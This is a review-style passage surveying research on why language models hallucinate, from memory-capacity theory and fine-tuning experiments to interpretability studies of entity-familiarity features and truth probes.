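| 10 | 0.1% | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.0003 |

At ten bits per fact, a model would accept only one false claim in a thousand as true. But each person has so many possible false dates that the model would still accept at least one for about three people in ten.

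Unlike a filter, which can only accept or reject, a language model can give a claim a middling score. Guo and Li prove that when the penalty is log-loss, the kind used in pretraining, the best strategy does not give middling scores to the false claims it can't rule out. The penalty is −ln x for a true claim with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. For a fixed amount of memory, exactly one strategy is best. It gives every fact the same high score, gives a share q* of the false claims that same score, and gives all the other false claims a score of zero.

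If a false claim has a score of 0.3 and no fact ever gets that score, the score already marks the claim as false. Lowering it to zero would reduce the penalty and take no extra memory, so the only false claims worth leaving above zero are those that share a score with some fact. The model could try to save memory by forgetting a few facts and scoring them at zero, but under log-loss the penalty for scoring a true claim at zero is infinite. The proof then shows that giving all the facts a single score takes the least memory.

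With 2 bits per fact and equal numbers of true and false claims in training, the best shared score is 0.8. This score is calibrated for that mixture, because out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 125 get a score of 0.8, and 100 of those are true. But among the 365 possible birthdays of one person, 92 get a score of 0.8 and only one of them is right.

No cutoff on the score can fix this, because a cutoff below 0.8 accepts all 91 false dates and one above 0.8 rejects every fact. Replacing low-confidence dates with "I don't know" would work for a model with a flat distribution over birthdays, but not when a false date has the same score as a true one.

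The model can accept fewer false claims if it also rejects some of the facts it has learned. With 2 bits of memory per fact, rejecting half the facts can cut the share of false claims it accepts from 25% to 1.6%. Guo and Li show that every rule for accepting or rejecting claims faces this trade-off, including the threshold that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof. As the number of possible false claims grows without limit, accepting none of them requires either unlimited memory or rejecting every claim.

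Membership testing needs extra memory to store birthdays because it doesn't use the rule that each person has only one. If the memory for the list of names isn't counted, 8.5 bits per person are enough to record every date exactly, while a filter with 8.5 bits per fact would still accept about one false date for each person. But the list does take memory, and without it a model can't tell when a person isn't on it.

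### Tests of the membership theorem

Guo and Li trained very small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all other 15-letter strings. Recording this set exactly would take about 58 bits per string. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters and stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which is roughly 1 to 4 bits per string.

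As the theorem predicts, the true strings clustered at high scores, along with a visible share of the false ones. The networks used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. The match was poorer when training put little weight on the true strings, because both sets of scores then spread out. Putting more weight on them was worse, because the networks then accepted far more false strings. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasize the rejection of false claims. The excess information over the minimum stayed between 12% and 20% when true strings made up 3% of the candidates or fewer, and rose to between 40% and 45% when they made up 30%.

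A second set of tests used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and ISBNs of real books in others. The researchers made the false ISBNs hard to spot by giving them prefixes from real ones and correct check digits. In all twelve runs, the model used 14 to 22% more information than the minimum. It did no better on ISBNs than on random numbers, so whatever it had learned about books in pretraining did not help it tell real ISBNs from false ones. Pretraining did make it learn much faster than a network trained from scratch.

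These fits are close, but the task was unusual. The researchers trained each network to label claims as true or false and gave it new labeled false claims throughout training. Pretraining text contains no such labels, and people mostly ask an assistant for an answer rather than asking it to judge one. The tests show that networks trained this way come close to the best possible trade-off, but they don't show how many of an assistant's wrong birthdays result from limited memory.

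### Rules and facts on one budget

Guo and Li argue that only a small part of a model's memory is available for arbitrary facts, even in a model with billions of parameters. Training gives priority to grammar and other regular patterns because they help with nearly every sentence, so learning them lowers the training penalty far more than learning one person's birthday does.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, turn this into an equation (Anxin Guo worked on both papers). They split the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts: the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. The last part is of no use for answering questions. If the total budget is C bits, rules take up at least C_rule, the record takes up at least C_rec, and the model recognizes all n arbitrary facts, then

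share of false claims accepted ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_rec)/n)

as long as false claims greatly outnumber facts. Suppose the budget is 10,000 bits, there are 1,000 arbitrary facts, and the model keeps no record of its examples. If the rules take up 2,000 bits, 8 bits are left for each fact and at least 0.4% of false claims pass. If the rules take up 5,000 bits, at least 3% pass.

Xu and colleagues built an artificial world of facts and rules. The rules resembled the everyday inference that if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. They trained transformers with 0.7 to 18 million parameters on all the arbitrary facts and some of those derived from the rules. In one experiment, they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 but kept the number of facts the same. With more rules, networks of the same size generally accepted more false claims about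 the arbitrary facts, though large enough networks accepted none.

The effect is in the predicted direction, but the researchers did not measure how much information went to rules and how much to facts. Their error count is also very sensitive to badly learned facts. They set the cutoff low enough to accept every true fact, so a single badly learned one can let in many false claims.

Rules can also free up memory. Wang and colleagues compared two sets of 8,192 questions. The model got 45% wrong when every answer was independent, but only 9% wrong when all the answers followed from about 820 basic facts. A rule is worth the space it takes up only if it replaces enough separate facts, and no rule can replace a list of arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

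### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers estimate a model's capacity by training it on random material, because they can calculate exactly how much information it contains. Allen-Zhu and Li used made-up biographies, with birth dates, universities and employers drawn at random. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. That would be enough for 1.6 billion birthdays if the names took up no space.

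Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure. They trained models on sequences of random tokens and calculated how many bits the model saved in describing each sequence. The total leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the estimate only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

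The figure depends on the material and the training. A similar test with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could memorize a given set of random facts perfectly. They got 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter for all but the smallest sets, counting every parameter. But in the largest set, 49,920 facts, 99% of the parameters were in the table that holds a row of numbers for each name, and the rest of the network needed only about 4,600. Leaving out that table, as many researchers do, makes capacity seem to grow much faster than the number of parameters. The experiment did not test whether the result would hold for real models, which have a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row for every new name.

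Basareh and colleagues also showed that poor training can easily be mistaken for a lack of capacity. When they tuned only two training settings, as earlier researchers had done, the networks needed far more parameters to store the same facts. This may explain a much more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), that memorizing every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

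Total capacity is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has stored a particular rare fact. Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model had about 253 million parameters, enough to store more than 1,000 bits per profile at 2 bits per parameter, but it gave correct answers only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters made up nearly all of its answers about these people, in faultless grammar.

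Useless text in the training data also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where each fact appeared 100 times, adding seven tokens of junk for every useful one cut the amount stored by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, although the model was given no explanation of the marker.

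### Storage and recall in released models

Invented references are a good test of the storage account, since few of them should be coverage errors. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall improved with the number of parameters and with how often the topic appeared in the training data. On the rarest topics, models filled in a template with made-up details. Larger models extended their recall to less cited topics rather than improving evenly, as one would expect if limited memory is filled with common material first. Size and topic frequency accounted for about 60% of the variation among 16 of the models. This is good evidence that invented references result partly from limited storage, though larger models may also differ from smaller ones in their training.

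Other evidence suggests that many errors concern facts the model has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article, typically about 100 words. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet when they had to answer ordinary questions without first writing out their reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. Recall meant answering correctly across different wordings and in both directions, such as which band first played at a certain club and where that band first played. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly.

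The fact-injection tests had shown signs of the same problem. With 8,192 injected facts, the DeepSeek model gave wrong answers to 33% of direct questions and to 57% of the same questions when they were reworded. Neither term in Wang and colleagues' formula describes such a failure, since the model has seen the fact and can produce it when the question is worded the right way.

The line between storage and recall is blurry, however. A model that has stored a fact in only a few bits may be able to recall it when 100 words of context have excluded most of the alternatives, but not when the question stands alone. Some of the facts that Calderon and colleagues count as stored may be like this. Their facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favor in training. A birthday mentioned once on an obscure web page is much less likely to be stored at all.

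## Experiments that change the training data

A fact that appears once in the training data should be harder for a model to recall than one that appears a thousand times. But according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), it is hard to estimate how common a fact is in a modern corpus, even with full access to the data. The paper's experiments therefore use invented facts, for example that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. Researchers who write the training data themselves can choose how often each fact appears, retrain the model with a different number, and see how the false answers change.

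### Varying the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used this method to test the singleton bound. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and any that did not match a real one counted as a hallucination. Miao and Kearns varied the share of singletons from 0 to 100% by changing how unevenly the training records repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share, from about 0 to about 50%.

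Under the theorem, the hallucination rate must be at least the singleton share minus the miscalibration, apart from small corrections. A rate of 50% with only singletons is therefore possible only if the model is badly miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns's result supports the predicted direction, but they did not try to check the inequality exactly because the strength of the effect varied with the type of model and data.

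The rise may have another cause. A set of 10,000 records contains at most 5,000 different ones if each appears at least twice, but 10,000 if each appears once. With more different records, a bigram model has more to mix up. After "drama", for example, it may pick any year that followed "drama" in training, even one that belongs to a different film. This error occurs because the model is too simple for its task, like the trigram model that confuses "her mind" with "his mind". The experiment changes the singleton share and the number of different facts together, so it cannot separate their effects.

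In a second test, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton share fixed and made the models less calibrated. They counted some training records one extra time, which made the models overconfident about them. With 312 extra records out of 5,000, the hallucination rate fell by half in some cases. They then fine-tuned four transformers, with roughly 60 to 770 million parameters, on 10,000 made-up biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% in T5-small, the smallest model, but increased them in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current assistants. Early repetition reduced the GPT-2 models' hallucination rate by 8 to 10%, and repetition at both stages made little difference to any of the four models.

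The drop for T5-small fits the theorem, which allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less. But the drop occurred in text that the model wrote freely, not in answers to questions. Repetition pushes the model toward records it has already seen, so it makes up fewer new ones. It doesn't help the model answer a question about a person the data never mention. When Miao and Kearns prompted T5-small for particular facts, its error rate leveled off after the repetition, while under ordinary training it kept falling slowly. They also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts everywhere.

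### When confident errors appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a model through training to see when it begins to make things up. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. The researchers drew every value at random, so knowing one fact about a person didn't help the model predict another. For each attribute of each person, they also held back five of the 25 sentence templates from training, to test whether the model had learned the fact or only memorized the sentences.

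At first the model learned only general statistics, for instance that a sentence about someone's education ends with one of 200 universities. Its training penalty then matched that of an ideal model with no information about individuals, which is ln 200, or about 5.3, for the university. The penalty stayed at that level for a long time, and for nearly twice as long when there were twice as many people. The model began to recall facts about particular people only after this plateau.

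During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place in the sentence where the answer goes. When the researchers trained a new model from the start with attention patterns taken from one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

The model began making confident errors about people who weren't in its training data at the same moment it began correctly recalling facts about people who were. Until then, it had spread its probability over the possible values. Afterwards, it concentrated probability on particular wrong values, though less strongly than on the answers for people in the training data.

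This fits poorly with the idea that a base model spreads its probability evenly over whatever the data leave open. That idea depends on training heavily penalizing confident guesses about unfamiliar people. But the researchers fixed the population in advance, so after the early part of training almost every name had already appeared, and there was little penalty for overconfidence about new ones. Web text keeps introducing new names, so training on it should keep penalizing overconfidence. A large base model may therefore be more cautious than this small one, but the experiment cannot settle that.

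When some people appeared in the training data much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, because the model needed fewer different examples to develop the attention patterns. But the model then took longer to learn about everyone else, because the rarest people appeared so seldom. Training worked best when it started with a small group of people and switched to the whole population later.

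### New facts that damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the trained model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, its recall of the old ones collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped it recover but did not prevent the early collapse. Fine-tuning on people it had already been trained on did not cause this collapse. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network without attention showed the same collapse, so the damage was probably in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which store associations.

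Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a slower version of this with real facts, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model. They asked the base model each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

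The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they reduced its accuracy only once it had learned them. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model fine-tuned on well-known facts for just as long scored 98.4%. Across all the sets, each 10% of the fine-tuning data that consisted of newly learned unknown facts was associated with a drop of about 0.8 percentage points in test accuracy.

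The label "unknown" is imprecise here because a model may have stored a fact that it cannot recall when asked directly, as Calderon and colleagues showed. Gekhman and colleagues also used test accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, so their figures do not measure how often a model would have made up an answer if it had learned to abstain.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, its accuracy ended at 96%.

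One possible cause is that the model's memory is full, so new facts displace old ones. Training on answers the model could not have known might also teach it to answer regardless of what it knows. Kaplan and colleagues favor a third explanation, interference between similar names. To compare the three, they taught the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

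The model learned both kinds completely, but the effects on its older knowledge were very different. A million facts with name-like labels cut its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. A million facts with random codes cut it by 4 points at most. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried labels in between, replacing one or two pieces of each name with random code. The more a label resembled a real name in the model's internal representation, the more the model forgot:

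| Label for the new place | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|
| Random code | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each fact links the internal representation of a name to an answer. Because the representations of "Bergadena" and "Milan" are close, strengthening the link from Bergadena to Greece also strengthens the link from Milan to Greece. If that second link becomes strong enough, the language model says Milan is in Greece. The representation of a random code is far from those of all real cities, so learning a fact about the code doesn't affect the facts about them.

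A full memory can't explain why a million coded facts did so little harm. The model also didn't have to lose old facts to learn new ones. When the researchers penalized the model for departing from its earlier output probabilities, it learned nearly as many of the 8,000 unknown facts and lost about 2 points instead of 15. Interference might also explain why the add-ons in Wang and colleagues' fact-injection tests did worse than a full memory would account for. It would fit the collapse in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment too, since the new people's names came from the same lists as the old people's names.

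Learning new facts may also make the newly learned answers more likely in unrelated contexts. Sun and colleagues (2025) found this effect, according to the summary of their work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

The test with made-up places covers only one relation, between places and countries. More ordinary fine-tuning causes a smaller drop in the score on known facts. Qwen 2.5-1.5B fell 7.4 points from its peak when fine-tuned on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

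### Answers that copy the unfamiliar examples

These experiments explain how a model can lose a fact better than they explain how it responds to a question it could never have answered. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that this response depends on a small part of the fine-tuning data, the questions that the base model could not answer.

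Researchers fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three versions of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They measured how familiar each question was by having the base model answer it 12 times and counting the errors. In the first version, every question came with its true answer. In the second, the unfamiliar questions came with "I don't know" instead. The third had the same number of "I don't know" replies, but spread them across questions regardless of familiarity.

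All three models mostly answered familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers alone gave more wrong answers, while the one trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions abstained more often. The model with unrelated "I don't know" replies abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The last result supports a claim from the theory of calibrated models that adding "I don't know" replies to the training text is not enough if those replies are unrelated to what the model doesn't know. An experiment that changed only the number of such replies would not have shown this.

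Kang and colleagues suggest that the model learns a blind guess. For a familiar question, it can lower its training penalty by using what it already knows. For an unfamiliar one it has nothing to use, so the easiest improvement is to match the general run of answers to unfamiliar questions. It then falls back on that pattern whenever a new question is unfamiliar. A multiple-choice test shows this most clearly. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions drifted toward half B and half C. When the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D, so were its guesses. (The pattern also appeared in training by reward.)

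The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well abstaining carries over to other subjects. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary assistant training. They broke the responses in a public set of conversations into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one when asked in several ways. They then built three training sets in which the model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

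| Training claims the base model could recall | Refusals, out of 500 | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| Half | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| None | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The number of refusals in training stayed the same, but the number in testing went from 4 to 214. Kang and colleagues' account may explain this. When all the training answers stick to material familiar to the model, only the refusals are paired with unfamiliar material, so unfamiliarity becomes a cue to refuse. When the answers also contain claims about unfamiliar material, unfamiliarity no longer serves as that cue.

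Despite this improvement, the model trained only on claims it could recall produced the fewest supported claims, because it refused so often. The number of claims per training answer also varied between the sets, from about 13 to 17, and Becker and colleagues ran this comparison with only one base model. Still, it is striking that training on half as many unknown claims did nearly as much harm.

Kaplan and colleagues measured wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, and they reject habit as the explanation. Their finding can be compatible with that of Kang and colleagues, who looked at questions the model had never been able to answer. Fine-tuning may well both damage a model's memory of old facts through interference and teach it a bad habit about unfamiliar ones.

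### Common facts that crowd out rarer ones

A model can also give a false answer because a more common fact overrides the correct one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. Suppose that many training sentences begin with "Happy" and continue "New Year", and a few continue "Groundhog Day". A model that gives too little weight to "Groundhog" will complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

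Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch on artificial token sequences that contained no false statements. The statements came in groups that shared most of their tokens. In each group, most statements led to a common answer and a few to a rare one, and only a distinguishing token showed which was right. The researchers then counted how often a model gave the common answer when the rare one was correct.

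They varied how much more frequent the common answer was, from 2:1 to 100:1, how long the shared wording was compared with the distinguishing token, and the size of the model. The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each. Every tenfold increase in the frequency ratio therefore added about the same amount, although the line must level off eventually. The formulas also predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on made-up facts, with an average error of 8%. (The paper gives the size of the artificial training set as both 19.6 million and 1.96 million tokens.)

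The effect of size is surprising, because larger models usually recall rare material better, as *Predictable Confabulations* found for scholarly references. But the tasks differ: a small model may not have stored a reference at all, while in the overshadowing test the model has to account for an exception to a strong pattern. If nearly every sequence with the same wording has the same answer, learning to give that answer whenever the wording appears is a sensible generalization, and a larger model may learn it more firmly.

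Released models make errors that look similar. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box. The model correctly said the cat had no chance of being alive when the prompt was short, but gave it a 50% chance when the prompt described the box at greater length. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly named Kaplan, who wrote a famous paper on scaling laws, as an author of a different paper with "Scaling Laws" in its title.

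Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on a larger scale in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists and a fact that ruled out one of them. They theorize that a model follows the association that was more frequent in its training data, even when the prompt supports the other answer. For instance, a model asked whether Einstein or Fermi is the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity might still pick Einstein, because his name and the theory so often occur together.

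Given only the names and the description, the models were wrong on between 2.5% and 37% of the questions. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong on more than 3.4%. Errors often occurred even when the model could recall the relevant facts. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 24% of the questions wrong, but in about three-fifths of those cases it correctly answered separate questions about the decisive fact for both scientists.

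A preference for famous names did not explain these errors. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the page views, length and links of their Wikipedia article, and found that every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2, with more reasoning, was wrong on 8% of those questions and 14% of the rest. Models have probably learned more about famous scientists and so can rule them out more easily. Hu and colleagues think the errors come from links between a scientist and a particular award, field or institution, but they did not count how often these links appear in training data. Their test shows that models can fail to use facts they have learned, but it does not show whether the frequency of these links causes the errors.

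### Errors the corpus contains and admissions it lacks

False statements in the training data are a separate source of error. Kalai and colleagues discuss them under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", with conspiracy theories as the example. Unlike a birthday that never appears in the data, a popular misconception gives the model an answer to learn, but the answer is wrong.

Unreliable recall and learned misconceptions need different corrections. In their main experiment, Becker and colleagues removed from the training answers every claim that the base model could not consistently recall. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 36% to 56%, but the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, rose only from 54.4% to 55.5%. This may be because a model can recall a misconception as consistently as a fact, in which case the filter would keep both.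 The comparison is only suggestive, because a multiple-choice test also differs from a biography in other ways.

Copied errors cannot explain all hallucinations, since overshadowing occurred in models that had never seen a false statement. The bigram models also hallucinated after training only on true film records. It is harder to say how much copying adds in web-scale training, because none of these experiments added false statements in known amounts, which would be the direct way to find out.

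Training text may also contain too few admissions of ignorance. People who don't know someone's birthday rarely write a web page to say so, so models have few examples of what to write in that situation. Adding more admissions of ignorance will help only if they concern facts the model hasn't learned, as Kang and colleagues' results show.

Abstention rates can vary widely between training recipes. *It's All Training* (2026) describes Baguettotron-MoE, a model trained in a single stage on synthetic text. It abstained on 67% of subjects outside the articles used as seeds for that text, and on 20% of subjects inside them. OLMoE, a model trained largely on web text, abstained on only 7% of the outside subjects. The two models differ in many ways besides the presence of admissions of ignorance in their training data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

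### From invented biographies to web text

Invented biographies are a good model of only some facts. In Zucchet and colleagues' data, a person's employer gives no hint of where the person lives. Real birthdays are almost that arbitrary, but most facts are easier to predict from other facts. A model that has learned that someone studied in Lyon can reasonably guess that the person speaks French, so its errors about real people may be less frequent and more plausible than the biographies suggest.

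Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts because a model might treat them differently from real ones. The experiment with made-up places later gave some support to this worry. Changing only the style of the invented names increased the damage to older knowledge from 2 points to 10.

The biographies also differ from a web corpus in that each person usually appears many times, often with little other text to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examines training mixtures in which biographies are only a small part. In one run of 32 billion tokens, biographies made up a tenth of the mixture, and each of 320,000 people appeared about 100 times. At much smaller shares, training for longer barely helped, because the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of the share. A fact may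 therefore be much harder to learn from a hundred appearances in a web corpus than from a hundred in a set of biographies.

The hallucination rates from these experiments therefore don't apply to a released assistant. In a bigram model of film records, a singleton share of 50% gave about 25% hallucinations, but that figure can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5 gets birthdays wrong. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold, particularly if it also appears in real data. Zhang and colleagues checked one effect in OLMo, an open model whose training corpus is public. More frequent facts again tended to displace less frequent ones, although the researchers caution that nobody can yet measure precisely how common a fact is in so much natural text.

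## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can rarely trace a released model's false answer back to particular training texts, but if they have access to the model's internal numbers, they can examine how it arrived at the answer. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a particular text, whereas its parameters stay the same for every text. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with something recognizable, such as the name of an athlete. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is false. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs, for example by strengthening a feature, to see how the output changes. A probe can show only that the activations contain some information, so researchers use steering to test whether that information affects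 the answer.

### A default to decline

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), Anthropic researchers studied refusals in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Their main example is Michael Batkin, a name the model has no information about. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball", as a base model might. When they asked which sport he plays, as a user would, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him.

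The researchers then traced which features helped start the apology. Features related to sports pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder toward apologizing. Features that respond to almost any user-assistant conversation switch on this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the effect, and they also seem to switch on whenever a name appears.

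The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features specific to Jordan activated features labeled "known entity" and "known answer", which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

The researchers could reverse both outcomes by steering the model. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features on the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

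The circuit can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The answer was plausible because Karpathy works on deep learning, but he did not write that famous paper. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, so the model guessed even though it apparently couldn't recall any of his papers. When Anthropic's researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer the question about Karpathy too.

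This explanation rests on a few prompts, and not every test supported it. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity, and they think they found only part of the mechanism.

### Familiar names and stored facts

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's open Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active on known names and almost never on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. In the two-billion-parameter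 model, a feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and a feature for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The chat version of this model normally declined to answer some questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made it decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature made it decline far fewer than normal. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

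The features also influenced how facts reach the answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of the network attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar. Zucchet and colleagues had found that their model could recall facts about individuals only after it developed this kind of attention.

The features that Ferrando and colleagues found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a familiarity signal that the base model already had. This could explain why Kang and colleagues' models learned from examples of particular unfamiliar questions to abstain on unfamiliar questions in general.

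A familiarity signal doesn't show whether a fact is right. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and steering still works on this wrong fact. An active "I don't know" feature also doesn't prove that the model lacks a fact. In a later Transformer Circuits Thread article, Anthropic's researchers had a Claude model play a preschool child when asked a question it could normally answer. The role strengthened its "I don't know" features.

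### Reading truth from activations

Other researchers have looked for signs that an answer itself is false. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) had four open models answer questions freely and trained probes on activations from different points in the text. The probes worked best on the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Many earlier probes had used the last token of the answer instead. On trivia questions, probing the words that carry the answer raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85, while the best measure based on the model's output scores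 reached 0.75. Across two models and three kinds of task, these probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

A probe at the end of the trivia question, before the model had written anything, reached 0.76. Much of the signal therefore seems to concern whether the model can answer the question at all. Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature of this kind that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 before the answer began. In ordinary text, the feature is active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

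Orgad and colleagues also report that a model's activations sometimes favor the correct answer while the model repeatedly gives a wrong one. But a probe that is more accurate overall than the model's output doesn't identify particular answers that the model "really" knew. The speaker in the talk *Cognitive Dissonance* imagines a model that answers 70% of questions correctly while a probe of its activations gets 75% right. This gap doesn't establish that the model has the truth in the other 5% of cases and conceals it. The probe could just as well be right and the output wrong on 15% of all questions, with the reverse on 10%.

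Scores close to 1 can come from very easy tests. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored at least 0.998 on statements written by the researchers, such as ones giving the capital of France as Paris or Berlin. The activations clearly distinguish well-known facts from obvious falsehoods, but such falsehoods are very different from the model's own wrong answers. A badly designed test can also reveal the answer to the detector. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out this flaw in a detector that compares activations from before and after the answer, because the "before" activations already encoded the answer's text.

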